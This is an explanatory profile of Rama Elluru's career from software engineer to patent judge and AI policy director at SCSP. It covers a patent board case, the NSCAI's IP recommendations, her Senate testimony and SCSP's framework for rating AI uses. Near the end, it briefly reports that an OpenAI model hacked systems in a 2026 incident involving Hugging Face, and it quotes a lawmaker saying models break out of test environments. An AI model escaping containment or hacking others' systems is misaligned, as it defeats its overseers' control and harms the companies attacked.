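# Rama Elluru: career in patent law and AI policy

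## How did Rama Elluru become a patent judge?

Rama G. Elluru is an American patent lawyer and former patent judge who works on AI policy at the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington nonprofit that makes recommendations on US technological competitiveness. Senators and patent journalists have asked for her views on AI and patents because few people in that debate have written software, litigated and ruled on patents, and worked on national security policy.

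### From software to patent law

Elluru earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and philosophy at Trinity University and began her career as a software engineer. Her early work included embedded software tools for F-16 fighter jets, according to *The AI Arms Race Runs Through the Patent System*, IPWatchdog's account of her June 2026 podcast interview. Embedded software is code that runs inside a machine such as an aircraft to perform a specific function.

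She then studied law at Washington and Lee. According to a 2024 conference biography from the ChIPs Network, a professional organisation for women in technology, law and policy, she took a master's degree in biochemistry and molecular biology at Georgetown after law school. The second science degree was useful because patent lawyers tend to specialise by technology. ChIPs describes her practice as analysing and litigating electrical engineering and biopharmaceutical patents, so she used both science degrees.

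She also clerked, which means doing legal research and drafting for a judge, at the International Trade Commission and the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. The commission is a federal agency that can block imports that infringe US patents. The court hears nearly all US patent appeals, including those from the tribunal on which she later sat. The evidence for the clerkships and the F-16 work comes from the 2026 interview. The podcast's episode page, IPWatchdog's *Is America's Patent System Ready for the AI Arms Race?*, repeats these claims but adds no independent evidence.

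How long she practised is uncertain. ChIPs says she practised for 20 years before she joined the United States Patent and Trademark Office (the Patent Office). SCSP, in a biography written after her time as a judge, credits her with more than 20 years of intellectual property law in all. These can both be true, but if she became a judge in 2012, the ChIPs figure would put the start of her legal career around 1992 and her total nearer 30 years, which "more than 20 years" would be an odd way to describe. An older ChIPs Network biography, written while she was still a judge, gives the same 20 years in almost the same words, so it is probably not independent evidence. The year of her law degree or first admission to a state bar would largely resolve the question, but none of these biographies gives either date. They also don't name her law firms or the judges she clerked for.

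### What a patent gives and what it demands

A patent lets its owner stop other people from making, using or selling an invention, normally until 20 years after the application. It doesn't guarantee the owner the right to use the invention, so someone who patents an improved telephone may still need permission from whoever holds the patent on the telephone. In return for the patent, the owner has to publish how the invention works, in enough detail for a competent person in the field to reproduce it. The document ends with numbered sentences called claims, which define what the patent covers. Much patent litigation is about the wording of these claims.

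Section 101 of the Patent Act and the court decisions on it determine patent eligibility, meaning which kinds of subject matter can be patented. Courts exclude laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas. For example, the company Sequenom had a patent on a method of finding fetal DNA in a pregnant woman's blood by copying the DNA in a sample and then detecting the part that the fetus inherited from its father. The Federal Circuit held the patent's claims invalid under Section 101, and the law firm Foley & Lardner (2015) warned that the decision could have wider effects across diagnostics and personalised medicine.

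Judges have trouble with the rule too. IPWatchdog's *8 New PTAB Judges Sworn in at USPTO* (2012) records a joke that Federal Circuit judge S. Jay Plager told about it when he swore in eight new patent judges in November 2012. He said that after a hiking accident in Alaska, his rescuers tested him for concussion by asking what makes an invention eligible for a patent. When he told them what his court had said, they were convinced he had a concussion.

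Section 103 separately bars patents on anything that a person of ordinary skill in the field would have found obvious in light of earlier work, which lawyers call the prior art. A person counts as an inventor by conceiving the invention, which means forming a complete idea of it in their mind. A technician who merely builds it to someone else's instructions has not conceived it.

### Joining the Board

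An administrative patent judge applies these rules on the Patent Trial and Appeal Board (PTAB), the Patent Office's tribunal. The judges have legal and technical training and hear cases without a jury, usually in panels of three. USPTO's *Patent Trial and Appeal Board (as of September 16, 2012)* sets out their statutory duties. The judges hear appeals from applicants whose applications an examiner has refused. They also conduct inter partes reviews, in which a challenger asks the Board to cancel claims in a granted patent.

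Inter partes review, which Congress had created in the America Invents Act of 2011, was new that September. The Board already had about 27,000 cases pending and needed judges fast. In a slide deck that December, *Patent Trial and Appeal Board Update*, Chief Judge Smith (2012) wrote that the Board had aimed to add 100 judges in fiscal year 2012. Since October 2011 it had reviewed the records of nearly 1,200 applicants, interviewed nearly 200 and picked 80. Smith wrote that the Board had 160 judges on 3 December, but IPWatchdog had quoted him a few weeks earlier as saying 175, up from 95 a year before. On either count, the Board had grown by more than half in about a year.

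Elluru probably joined during this expansion, but the exact date is uncertain. The Org's *Rama G. Elluru*, a profile on a site that publishes organisation charts, lists her as a judge from June 2012 to October 2021 but cites no official record. June 2012 is plausible because it falls in the middle of the hiring drive. She was not among the eight judges Plager swore in that November, so she could have started either before or after then.

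There is firm evidence that Elluru was a patent judge by 23 October 2014, when a final decision in *Ariosa Diagnostics v. Verinata Health, Inc* listed her on the panel (Scheiner, 2014). According to Patexia's summary of the case, the challenger filed it on 10 May 2013 and the Board opened its review on 25 October 2013. The summary lists the same three judges, but panels can change during a case, so it does not prove that Elluru was there from the beginning. An appointment notice from the Patent Office or a signed decision from 2012 would be much stronger evidence for The Org's date.

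### One challenge, from petition to decision

Anyone except the patent's owner can ask for an inter partes review, as the lawyers Maloney, Peters and Gosse (2020) explained in a Supreme Court filing. The challenger is often a company that the owner has sued. One such challenger in 2017 was Ooma, which sells internet telephone service. Deep Green Wireless had sued it in federal court in California over a patent on a device that lets telephones, fax machines and modems share phone lines.

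Elluru was one of three judges, with Daniel Galligan and Sharon Fenick, who heard Ooma's challenge in *Ooma, Inc. v. Deep Green Wireless LLC*. Fenick wrote the 2018 decision. Neither Elluru nor Galligan dissented, so Elluru shares responsibility for the result, though nobody outside the panel can tell which parts of the reasoning were hers.

Ooma filed its petition on 8 June 2017. A petition has to identify the challenged claims and the grounds for challenging each. Ooma challenged fourteen claims, using earlier patent documents and a declaration from an expert, Harry Bims. Deep Green filed a preliminary response.

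The panel then had to decide whether the challenge deserved a trial at all. The statute requires a reasonable likelihood that the challenger will defeat at least one claim, and plenty of petitions get no further. In July 2015, for example, another panel that included Elluru refused to review a patent belonging to the chipmaker AMD, in a decision by Arpin (2015), in *LG Electronics, Inc. v. Advanced Micro Devices, Inc*. (The Office has tightened this stage since she sat. The USPTO lists among its leading decisions a January 2026 ruling in which its Director dealt with pairs of petitions against the same claims, and told the Board to open at most one for each patent.)

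On 18 December 2017 the panel opened the review Ooma had requested. It covered all fourteen claims, but not all of Ooma's grounds. The Board has one year from opening a review to issue its final decision, as the law firm Jones Day notes on its PTAB blog.

The trial was conducted mostly in writing. Deep Green filed its main response on 5 March 2018. Then the Supreme Court held, in *SAS Institute v. Iancu*, that the Board could not open a review of only some of the claims in a petition. The panel applied the ruling on 3 May by adding the grounds it had left out to the review. The two companies agreed to drop the arguments based on one earlier patent, Deep Green supplemented its response, and Ooma replied on 8 June. The lawyers argued the case before the judges on 13 August.

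Claim 35 was the model for the other claims. It covers an apparatus with a network connection, a wireless connection, a processor, a circuit for routing calls, and a "discrimination circuit" that detects incoming voice signals among other digital data. Ooma had to show that the claim was more likely than not unpatentable, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. A court would have required clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, which is one reason companies facing a patent suit like to go to the Board.

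Ooma first argued that a single earlier patent, Gernert, anticipated the claim, meaning that it already contained every part of it. Gernert described a box that joins a wireless office network to the telephone system. The panel found everything in it except the discrimination circuit. Gernert's box sent packets to different exits, but Ooma had not shown that the components it pointed to could identify which packets carried voice. In its reply, Ooma added that such circuits were available off the shelf. The judges refused to consider this because a challenger may not raise a new argument in its reply.

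Ooma did better when it combined Gernert with an AT&T patent on a home gateway. AT&T's processor distinguishes between kinds of traffic and gives voice priority over data, so between them the two documents covered the whole claim. That alone does not make an invention obvious. Fenick listed the facts that a judge has to establish:

- the scope and content of the prior art
- the differences between the prior art and the claim
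- the level of ordinary skill in the field
- any secondary evidence, such as commercial success (neither side offered any)

The panel also needed a reason why an ordinary engineer would have combined the two devices. Deep Green argued that there was none, because the devices had different purposes and no engineer would attach AT&T's entire appliance to Gernert's box. The panel answered that the test is what the two documents together would have suggested to a skilled reader, not whether the parts fit together physically. Deep Green's expert had testified that a network like Gernert's could hold a couple of hundred devices, so an engineer would have seen the need to protect calls from data traffic. Gernert had also proposed a flag on voice packets so that equipment could treat them differently.

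Ooma's remaining argument started from an IBM gateway with no wireless connection. It failed because Ooma did not explain why an engineer would add wireless to the gateway itself and not somewhere else on the networks, though it did say that wireless would make the system more mobile.

Ariosa had run into the same difficulty in 2014, when it challenged all 18 claims of Verinata's patent. The National Law Review's *Ariosa Diagnostics v. Verinata Health, Inc* reports that Ariosa had not adequately explained how a skilled person would have combined the separate elements of the earlier work. After an appeal sent the case back to the Board, the same three judges issued another decision in August 2016, *Ariosa Diagnostics v. Verinata Health, Inc* (Green, 2016).

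In Ooma's case, the panel issued its final decision on 17 December 2018, one day before the deadline. It held all fourteen claims unpatentable as obvious over Gernert and AT&T.

Deep Green appealed to the Federal Circuit over the word "incoming". It argued that incoming voice signals arrive from the telephone line, whereas Gernert's flagged packets travelled from a desk phone out to the line. The panel had reasoned that a signal leaving the phone is still incoming to the circuit that receives it. The court upheld that reading by two votes to one on 31 March 2020, with the majority opinion by Chen (2020) in *Deep Green Wireless LLC v. Ooma, Inc*. Under the rule for petitions as old as Ooma's, the Board had to give claims their broadest reasonable interpretation, so the panel's reading needed only to be reasonable.

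Judge Kimberly Moore dissented. She counted 21 uses of "incoming" in the patent, all compatible only with signals moving from the line towards the phones, and complained that the majority had found the Board's reading "not wrong enough to be unreasonable". She seems to have the stronger case on the language of the patent, and Chen allows in a footnote that Deep Green's reading may well be the better one. The Patent Office dropped the broadest-reasonable rule for petitions filed on or after 13 November 2018 and now reads claims as the courts do. Deep Green might have won the point under that approach.

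Deep Green asked for a rehearing, and the judges turned it down on 2 June 2020 in the Federal Circuit's *Deep Green Wireless LLC v. Ooma, Inc* (2020). By then, Elluru was on temporary assignment to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, where she started in September 2019, according to The Org.

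## How did she move into AI policy, and what is her post now?

Elluru moved into AI policy in 2019, when the Patent Office lent her to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Congress had created the independent commission to recommend how the United States should develop AI for national security. Its 15 members included former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Safra Catz of Oracle and Andy Jassy of Amazon. All 15 approved the final report, which the commission delivered to Congress and the executive branch on 1 March 2021.

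The assignment was a detail, so she kept her post at the Patent Office while she worked for the commission. This explains why The Org shows the two posts overlapping for two years, with both ending in October 2021. Her biography at the Special Competitive Studies Project confirms the detail but gives no dates, so The Org is the only source for the exact months. It's unclear whether she decided any cases during this time. A Board decision from 2020 or 2021 with her name on the panel would show that she did.

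### Responsible AI

Elluru was a Director of Research and Analysis at the commission, where she worked on responsible AI and intellectual property (IP), which covers patents, copyrights, trade secrets and similar rights.

Elluru co-wrote *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) with three others. The paper gives practical advice to national security agencies. The commission had published an earlier version in July 2020, and it drew on the work for two chapters of its final report, on confidence in AI systems and on civil liberties.

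The authors were trying to solve a specific problem. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had already adopted principles for AI, such as a promise to minimise unintended bias, but a principle like that doesn't tell the people who build a system what to do on Monday morning. The paper therefore covers five areas:

- democratic values and the rule of law
- engineering practices
- system performance
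- how people and AI systems work together
- accountability and governance

For each area, the paper describes a current problem, recommends practices, and identifies where more research is needed because no good practice exists yet.

One of their examples is a military tool that looks for service members with potentially career-ending health conditions so that doctors can intervene early. They compared it to a commercial system from Optum that recommended which patients should get extra care. That system had processed millions of Americans, and an analysis found that it put black patients at a substantial disadvantage to white patients, a mistake the military could easily have repeated.

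Outsiders could comment before the commission finished. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021) is a response to the Key Considerations, based partly on a workshop the institute held in September 2020.

### Chapter 12 and the Senate hearing

Chapter 12 of the final report, on IP, has no byline. The best evidence for Elluru's part in it comes from Senator Christopher Coons, who said when introducing her at a Senate hearing in June 2023 that she had led the commission's IP efforts. Senators often base these introductions on biographies that witnesses supply, so the description may be her own.

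The hearing took place on 7 June 2023 before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Intellectual Property. Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, chaired it, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina was the senior Republican. It was the first in a series on AI and IP. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024), lists five witnesses:

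- Corey Salsberg, head of IP affairs at the drug company Novartis
- Laura Sheridan, head of patent policy at Google
- Ryan Abbott, a law professor who runs test cases seeking patents for inventions made by AI
- John Villasenor, a professor of law and engineering at UCLA
- Elluru, for SCSP

Each of the five speakers had five minutes. Four mostly discussed how patent law should treat inventions made with AI. Elluru, who spoke last, presented Chapter 12 and argued that patents belong in national security strategy.

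She argued that AI is a foundational technology, like electricity, that other technologies will build on, and that the countries that lead in it will have stronger economies and more influence over everyone else. The United States and its allies need to stay ahead, she said, because China uses AI to watch its citizens and oppress minorities. She said America has beaten earlier technological rivals by innovating, and patents have been an important incentive to innovate. She added that patents matter more now because private companies fund most technology development in the United States. These companies need to expect a return on their research, while a government can order the research it pays for.

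In Chapter 12, *Intellectual Property* (2021), NSCAI complained that the United States had no policy to match this reasoning. Most of the government's coordinated IP work dealt with enforcement and theft, and no agency had the power both to develop a national IP policy and to carry it out. Meanwhile, China subsidized patent filings, its provinces and cities set patent quotas, and its law allowed courts to award five times the damages for wilful infringement.

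The commission wanted the President to issue an executive order making IP a national priority. The order would require the Commerce Secretary to draft reforms with the director of the Patent Office. The Vice President would then decide which reforms belonged in the country's security, economic and technology strategies, as chair of the Technology Competitiveness Council, a new White House body, or of a task force if the council did not exist.

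Elluru presented the same plan to the Senate but gave the Patent Office a slightly larger role. When Tillis asked her what a whole-of-government approach would look like, she described a single entity with IP expertise, led by both the Commerce Secretary and the Patent Office director. Other agencies would provide resources to support the director.

The drafters of the reforms would also have to assess ten questions. Some are about patent law, such as whether courts exclude too much from patenting and how to treat inventorship when AI is involved. Several are about China, including theft and how Chinese filings affect American inventors. Others are about cooperation, such as whether disputes over who owns IP discourage companies from working with the government. The commission described the list as incomplete and mostly left the answers to the drafters, so Chapter 12 is more a plan for making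 IP policy than a set of new patent rules.

### Do China's patent numbers matter?

The commission supported its case with these figures.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Applications at the national patent office, 2009 | 456,000 | 241,000 |
| Applications at the national patent office, 2019 | 621,000 | 1,400,000 |
| International applications, 2019 | 57,840 | 58,990 |
| Patents declared essential to 5G, by February 2020 | 2,163 | 5,708 |

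The commission wrote that China's patent office received about three times as many applications as the American one in 2019, but the commission's own figures give a ratio of about 2.3. China led by only 2% on international applications, which companies use to seek protection in several countries. The 5G row covers only the two largest filers from each country, Huawei and ZTE for China and Qualcomm and Intel for the United States. It counts patents that the companies themselves declared essential, and the commission accused Chinese companies of declaring too many.

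Subsidies and quotas also reward filing whether or not an invention is any good. At the hearing, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee said that China had made 1.59 million patent filings in 2021, twice the American number, and had accounted for nearly 75% of the world's AI patents over the previous decade. Elluru replied that quantity does not always mean quality.

A few minutes later, Sheridan told the same senators that US companies held 70% of all AI patents as of 2018. That is hard to reconcile with Blackburn's 75%, and nobody at the hearing tried to explain the difference. The two figures probably count different things, such as applications versus patents in force, or patents worldwide versus patents in selected countries. Either figure alone would give a misleading impression of who is ahead.

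Elluru argued that the United States should worry about Chinese patents, even if many are weak, because China uses the totals to claim that it is winning the technology competition. The commission gave a second reason, which seems stronger to me because it holds even if nobody believes that claim.

Prior art includes published patent applications from any country and in any language. Every published Chinese application therefore adds to what an American examiner has to search, and any of them might describe part of what an American inventor wants to patent. Even a weak application can count against a later one if it disclosed the idea first. The commission didn't estimate how many American applications fail this way.

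Blackburn also complained that Huawei and ZTE were using the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, Elluru's old tribunal, to attack American patents. Elluru agreed that China was using the American system against the United States. She said there was an issue with "real parties in interest", the legal term for whoever is actually behind a challenge, but gave no examples.

She was more measured about the overall race, telling Tillis that the United States led in AI, "but barely". In her written answers to him after the hearing, *Questions from Senator Tillis for Ms. Rama Elluru* (2023), she credited the United States with better algorithms, chip design, talent and patent quality, and China with more patent citations and better access to some kinds of data. Citations are a common rough measure of a patent's quality, but a country with far more patents will tend to collect more citations in total,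 so citations per patent would be a fairer test of her claim about quality.

China's position has since strengthened further, at least by volume. Cohen (2025) told the Senate that China had overtaken the United States as the world's most active IP system. The Council for Innovation Promotion (C4IP), which campaigns for stronger patent rights, reports in *To Compete with China, America Must Protect its IP Advantage* (2026) that China leads in total AI patent output.

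A more basic objection to Elluru's case is that American AI companies already seem to be inventing and patenting plenty. Senator Alex Padilla of California pointed out that more than 15% of US patent applications published in 2020, almost 80,000, were for AI technologies, and asked whether that meant the patent laws were working. Sheridan said that AI innovation was flourishing. Elluru answered that the law was too uncertain, which may be true but doesn't explain the growth.

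The growth doesn't prove her wrong either. AI was improving quickly, so filings would probably have risen under almost any patent law, and they might have risen faster under a clearer one. The commission cited evidence that investment had moved away from industries that depend on patents, but its source was a report for an alliance of startups and investors, who may well benefit from stronger patents. The commission also acknowledged in an endnote that respondents to a Patent Office survey were almost evenly split on whether AI inventions needed new IP rights.

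### What became of the recommendations

It's unclear how much of Chapter 12 the government has adopted. It apparently hadn't adopted the central recommendation by mid-2023, because when Tillis asked what Congress should do, Elluru repeated the commission's plan almost word for word. In June 2026 she told IPWatchdog that IP policy "should be as strategic in our national frameworks" as foreign and defence policy, which suggests she still didn't think the government had acted. A search of the Federal Register, which publishes executive orders, would show whether any President had issued the one she wanted.

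The commission's advice on funding got further, at least in writing. In a 2024 roadmap, the Senate AI Working Group encouraged senators to raise AI spending to the level the NSCAI had recommended.

Other advocates have kept making Elluru's case. In *Protecting Intellectual Property for National Security*, Gupta, Iancu and colleagues (2025) urged the new administration to revitalise the IP system. Iancu (2026) told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Andrei Iancu* that IP was critical to national security. Inglis (2026) wrote in *Former Trump, Biden officials* that American leaders had stood by while the IP system crumbled. In *Beyond the China IP Theft Narrative*, Borges (2026) argued, as the commission had, that focusing on theft is too narrow a way to think about China and IP.

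This support is weaker than it looks, because many of these people work together. Andrei Iancu, a former Patent Office director, co-chairs C4IP. In 2023, SCSP was exploring Chapter 12's questions with a project he headed at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation. Borges was one of his co-authors in 2025. C4IP's *Op-ed In Brief* (2026) summarises an article with a similar message by David Kappos and Mark Cohen. Kappos is also a former Patent Office director and co-chairs C4IP, and the commission had cited Cohen's blog in Chapter 12.

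### From the commission to SCSP

SCSP is in many ways the commission's private successor. Schmidt founded it in October 2021 and chairs it. Its chief executive, Ylli Bajraktari, was the commission's executive director, and its chief operating officer, Michael Gable, was the commission's chief of staff. SCSP's staff page from December 2025 lists earlier work for the commission for at least a dozen of its people. Its past and present advisers include Eric Horvitz, Mignon Clyburn and José-Marie Griffiths, three of the four commissioners who oversaw the work on responsible AI.

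SCSP differs from the commission mainly in being a nonprofit outside the government. Congress set up the commission to give advice and then close, whereas SCSP can keep pressing its recommendations for as long as it has funding. SCSP's *About* describes its aim as helping the United States win a technological and economic competition before 2030.

The Org says Elluru joined SCSP in October 2021, which would make her one of SCSP's first employees. Coons told the 2023 hearing that Elluru led a team working on AI governance and IP policy. She told the hearing that SCSP was also preparing recommendations on open-source AI models, which anyone can download and use.

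Part of her job has been to persuade security specialists that patents are relevant to them. She told IPWatchdog that some of the industry professionals she met in her national security work did not at first see why IP should be part of the discussion. Iancu and Paul Michel, a former chief judge of the Federal Circuit, helped change their minds with examples of how IP had shaped the American economy.

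### Her current title

In August 2026, SCSP's staff page, *Who We Are*, listed her as Senior Director for Governance and Intellectual Property. This is the newest source for her post, but IPWatchdog had called her a Senior Advisor two months earlier.

| Date | Title | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Senior Director, Society and Intellectual Property | Senate Judiciary Committee |
| April 2024 | Senior Director for Society and Intellectual Property | Special Competitive Studies Project |
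| December 2025 | Senior Director for Governance and Intellectual Property | SCSP |
| March 2026 | Senior Director | IPWatchdog, contributor page |
| June 2026 | Senior Advisor | IPWatchdog, interview |
| August 2026 | Senior Director, Governance and Intellectual Property | SCSP |

The word "Society" in her title was replaced by "Governance" sometime between April 2024 and December 2025, though The Org still shows the older title. The description of her work stayed the same, so perhaps only the title changed.

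The conflict over "Senior Advisor" is harder to resolve. Staff pages can go out of date, and apart from the title, SCSP has not changed the wording of her biography since 2024. But SCSP revised the page between December 2025 and August 2026, adding employees and changing several colleagues' titles, and left hers unchanged. IPWatchdog might have made a mistake, or she might have taken on a different role that SCSP had not yet listed. A statement from Elluru or SCSP would settle it.

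## How does she think AI should be regulated?

Elluru thinks the government should regulate particular uses of AI, starting with those that could do the most good or harm. The most detailed version of this approach is the *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases*, which SCSP and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory published in November 2023.

The framework is for regulators that each oversee one sector, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices. These agencies can't examine every use of AI, so the framework helps them choose which uses to examine. It leaves the agency to decide whether to encourage a use, put conditions on it or ban it.

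The European Union was drafting its AI Act at the time, which also sorts AI systems by risk. According to Axios' *A new way to classify powerful AI*, the framework's developers worried that the draft's risk categories were too rigid and didn't account for benefits. They wanted something regulators could update more easily than a law.

It's unclear how much of the framework is Elluru's own work. The document credits the staff of the two organisations and names no authors. SCSP quoted her at length in its announcement, but it named Stephanie Tolbert as the laboratory's study lead and gave Elluru no equivalent role. Elluru was probably closely involved, since she led SCSP's team on AI governance and in June of that year had told the Senate that the country needed an American model for identifying high-consequence uses.

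### How a regulator would use the framework

A regulator first judges quickly whether a use of AI could plausibly affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or bring large benefits. If not, the assessment ends. Otherwise the regulator lists the possible harms and benefits, scores them, and decides whether the use is highly consequential. It then checks again from time to time, because both the software and how people use it can change.

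Regulators can do this when they foresee a new application, when a company is developing or proposing one, or after an existing system has had a large effect. SCSP and the laboratory also want regulators to record their reasoning and publish their decisions in a registry for public comment, with exceptions for national security and justified trade secrecy.

The framework has ten categories of harm, each with a matching category of benefit.

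| Harm and benefit categories | Example of a harm | Example of a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Physical injury / health | Missed tumour on a scan | Earlier detection of disease |
| Psychological injury / health | Addiction | Companionship |
| Opportunity loss / access | Discrimination in hiring | Hiring on merit |
| Economic loss / access | Biased credit decisions | Fair access to credit |
| Liberty loss / protection | False accusation | Less bias in sentencing |
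| Privacy loss / protection | Collecting data without consent | Fraud detection |
| Negative / positive environmental impact | Unnecessary carbon emissions | Better disaster prediction |
| Manipulation / incentivisation | Disinformation | Personalised teaching |
| Social detriment / improvement | Election interference | Automated fact-checking |
| Operational degradation / improvement | Loss of workers' skills | Higher productivity |

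The same technology can do harm or good, depending on how people use it. Software that reads facial expressions is harmful if someone uses it to manipulate people, but beneficial if it helps doctors manage a child's pain. This is probably the best reason to regulate uses, because a rule about the software itself would have to treat both cases alike.

### An example: software that reads scans

The paper contains no full worked example, but its lists include missed tumours and earlier diagnosis, so software that reads hospital scans makes a good test. The software clearly passes the first step, since a mistake could kill someone.

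The regulator then scores each harm and benefit, using words or numbers. With numbers, it rates each harm from 1 to 5 on four measures of severity and four of likelihood. It divides each total by the maximum possible, then multiplies the two results to get the harm's magnitude. It scores benefits the same way, but with only two measures of likelihood. The scores here are invented for illustration.

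| Measure | Missed tumour | Earlier diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Scale (how acute the effect is) | 5 | 5 |
| Scope (how widely people feel it) | 3 | 4 |
| Disproportionality / proportionality across groups | 3 | 4 |
| Duration | 5 | 5 |
| **Severity / impact** | 16/20 = 0.8 | 18/20 = 0.9 |
| Probability | 2 | 4 |
| Frequency | 2 | 3 |
| Difficulty of catching the problem in time | 4 | – |
| Difficulty of opting out | 4 | – |
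| **Likelihood** | 12/20 = 0.6 | 7/10 = 0.7 |
| **Magnitude** | 0.48 | 0.63 |

The benefit is larger than the harm, but both are fairly high, so this use is highly consequential in both directions and the regulator still needs to pay attention to it. The FDA might approve the software on condition that a radiologist also looks at every scan, and reassess it if hospitals start using it on different kinds of patients.

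The regulator still has to decide how high a score is high enough, and the framework includes several tests but no thresholds. Suppose the regulator looks for any category of harm that scores above 0.4. The missed tumour alone would meet that threshold at 0.48. But one method in the framework is to average all the harms in a category, and physical injury contains four others, including damage to infrastructure and exposure to unhealthy agents. If the regulator gave each of these the minimum score, the average would fall to about 0.13, well below the threshold. The framework allows weighted averages and allows a single harm to be enough, so a sensible regulator could avoid this mistake, but one that wanted to avoid work could average the scores this way on purpose.

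The arithmetic is also less precise than it looks. The authors warn that a 4 doesn't mean exactly twice as much as a 2, but their formula adds and multiplies the scores as if it did, so it would be unwise to conclude much from the gap between 0.48 and 0.63. The scores are more useful as a record of what the regulator thought, which others can challenge.

The authors call the framework a starting point that needs more input from regulators. It's unclear whether any agency has used it.

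### Why count the benefits?

Elluru told Axios that failing to reap AI's benefits is "actually a big harm in itself". In the scan example, if a regulator blocks software that would have found tumours earlier, some patients will die who could have lived. Nobody will know who they were, so people are unlikely to blame the regulator, but they would certainly blame it for approving software that missed a tumour. Writing down the benefits is a way to correct for the resulting bias against approval.

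The weakness of this argument is that companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate the benefits of their products, and there may be little evidence to check their claims against before a product is in use. The paper acknowledges that early assessments may have to rely on limited information and hypothetical assumptions.

### Existing regulators first

At the June 2023 Senate hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut asked about creating a new agency for AI. Elluru said that existing regulators should use the powers they have in the short and medium term. She called exploring a new agency "a great idea" but said it would take time, so the government should pursue both at once.

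Other witnesses gave examples of what existing regulators can do, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. Villasenor pointed out that a company whose AI discriminates illegally in hiring already breaks the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Salsberg said that more than 100 applications to the FDA in 2021 involved AI or machine learning.

Coons worried that regulation would favour rich, established companies over startups. Elluru answered that regulators should focus on high-consequence uses. Abbott explained that rules burden small firms more than companies like Google and Novartis, which have large teams to deal with them, so heavy requirements make more sense for riskier uses. This approach would help a startup that makes a photo editor, but not one that makes software for reading scans.

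Blumenthal also raised the problem of openly released models. Meta had released its LLaMA model that February, and he said no one can recall such a model once it is out. Elluru took no position because SCSP was still working on its recommendations, but she offered to follow up with his office.

### Fraud, jobs and education

In her June 2026 interview with IPWatchdog, Elluru mentioned using a family code word to guard against scammers who clone a relative's voice. Voice cloning is a hard case for her approach to regulation. A company that sells software that reads medical scans will tell the FDA what it is for, but scammers won't tell a regulator how they plan to use a cloning tool. The government can punish scammers afterwards, or it can require the makers of cloning tools to build in safeguards, which means regulating the tool as well as the use.

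She also expected near-term pain for workers, even if AI eventually creates new opportunities as earlier technologies did. IPWatchdog's account adds that AI may disrupt entry-level jobs and that education will have to adapt, with employers, universities and policymakers working more closely so that graduates have the right skills. It doesn't make clear whether she or the host made each point. She did say that people need to learn about AI through direct experience rather than from hype or headlines.

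She had sounded more optimistic in 2023, when she told Tillis that AI would "raise the boats for everyone" and make small businesses more productive. Both views could be right, since a small firm might become more productive by hiring fewer junior staff.

Job losses are also hard to address with the framework. It lists the devaluation of occupations as an economic harm, but the losses could come from thousands of uses that each look minor. Its suggested check for whether small harms add up covers only one system at a time, so it wouldn't catch small harms spread across many.

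### Should the government regulate models instead?

The main alternative is to regulate the most capable models before anyone knows what people will use them for. Members of Congress had three such proposals under discussion in December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They differ mainly in how much control they give the government:

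- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards and would rely on independent organisations to check models.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models even before internal use, and the government could limit how fast the models' capabilities grow.

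The best argument for this approach is that a model can do damage before anyone puts it to use. In July 2026, after a hack by an OpenAI model, a House bill proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded to the same incident, which involved the AI company Hugging Face, by pushing for rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

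SCSP's framework would have been little help here. It covers harms from developing AI, but regulators would use it to assess a new system as people would deploy and use it. A model still in testing may have no customers and no obvious sector, so it's hard to say which regulator should oversee it.

The scoring method also gives too little weight to rare catastrophes. A harm with the worst possible severity and the lowest possible likelihood gets a magnitude of 0.2, while one that scores 3 on everything gets 0.36. A regulator that followed the scores would therefore prioritize the moderate harm, even if the other could kill millions of people.

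Elluru's point about lost benefits is also weaker for the most capable models. Delaying a useful model loses some of its benefits, but most will still arrive later. If a company openly releases a dangerous model, nobody can recall it, so the only good time to test it is before release. Companies could do the testing themselves, but the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) argued in a letter with more than a dozen other organisations that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow.

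However, rules for the most capable models would miss a lot of ordinary harm. The July 2026 version of Trahan's bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Hiring software that unfairly rejects thousands of applicants would not meet that definition, nor would software that misses tumours one patient at a time. Neither product needs an especially powerful model, and the officials who already enforce employment law or approve medical devices know far more about these problems than a new AI regulator would.

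Existing regulators can also start sooner. Hashim and his colleagues think the SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three proposals, but most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, which they consider a very long wait given how fast AI is advancing. The Commerce Secretary, however, would get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately.

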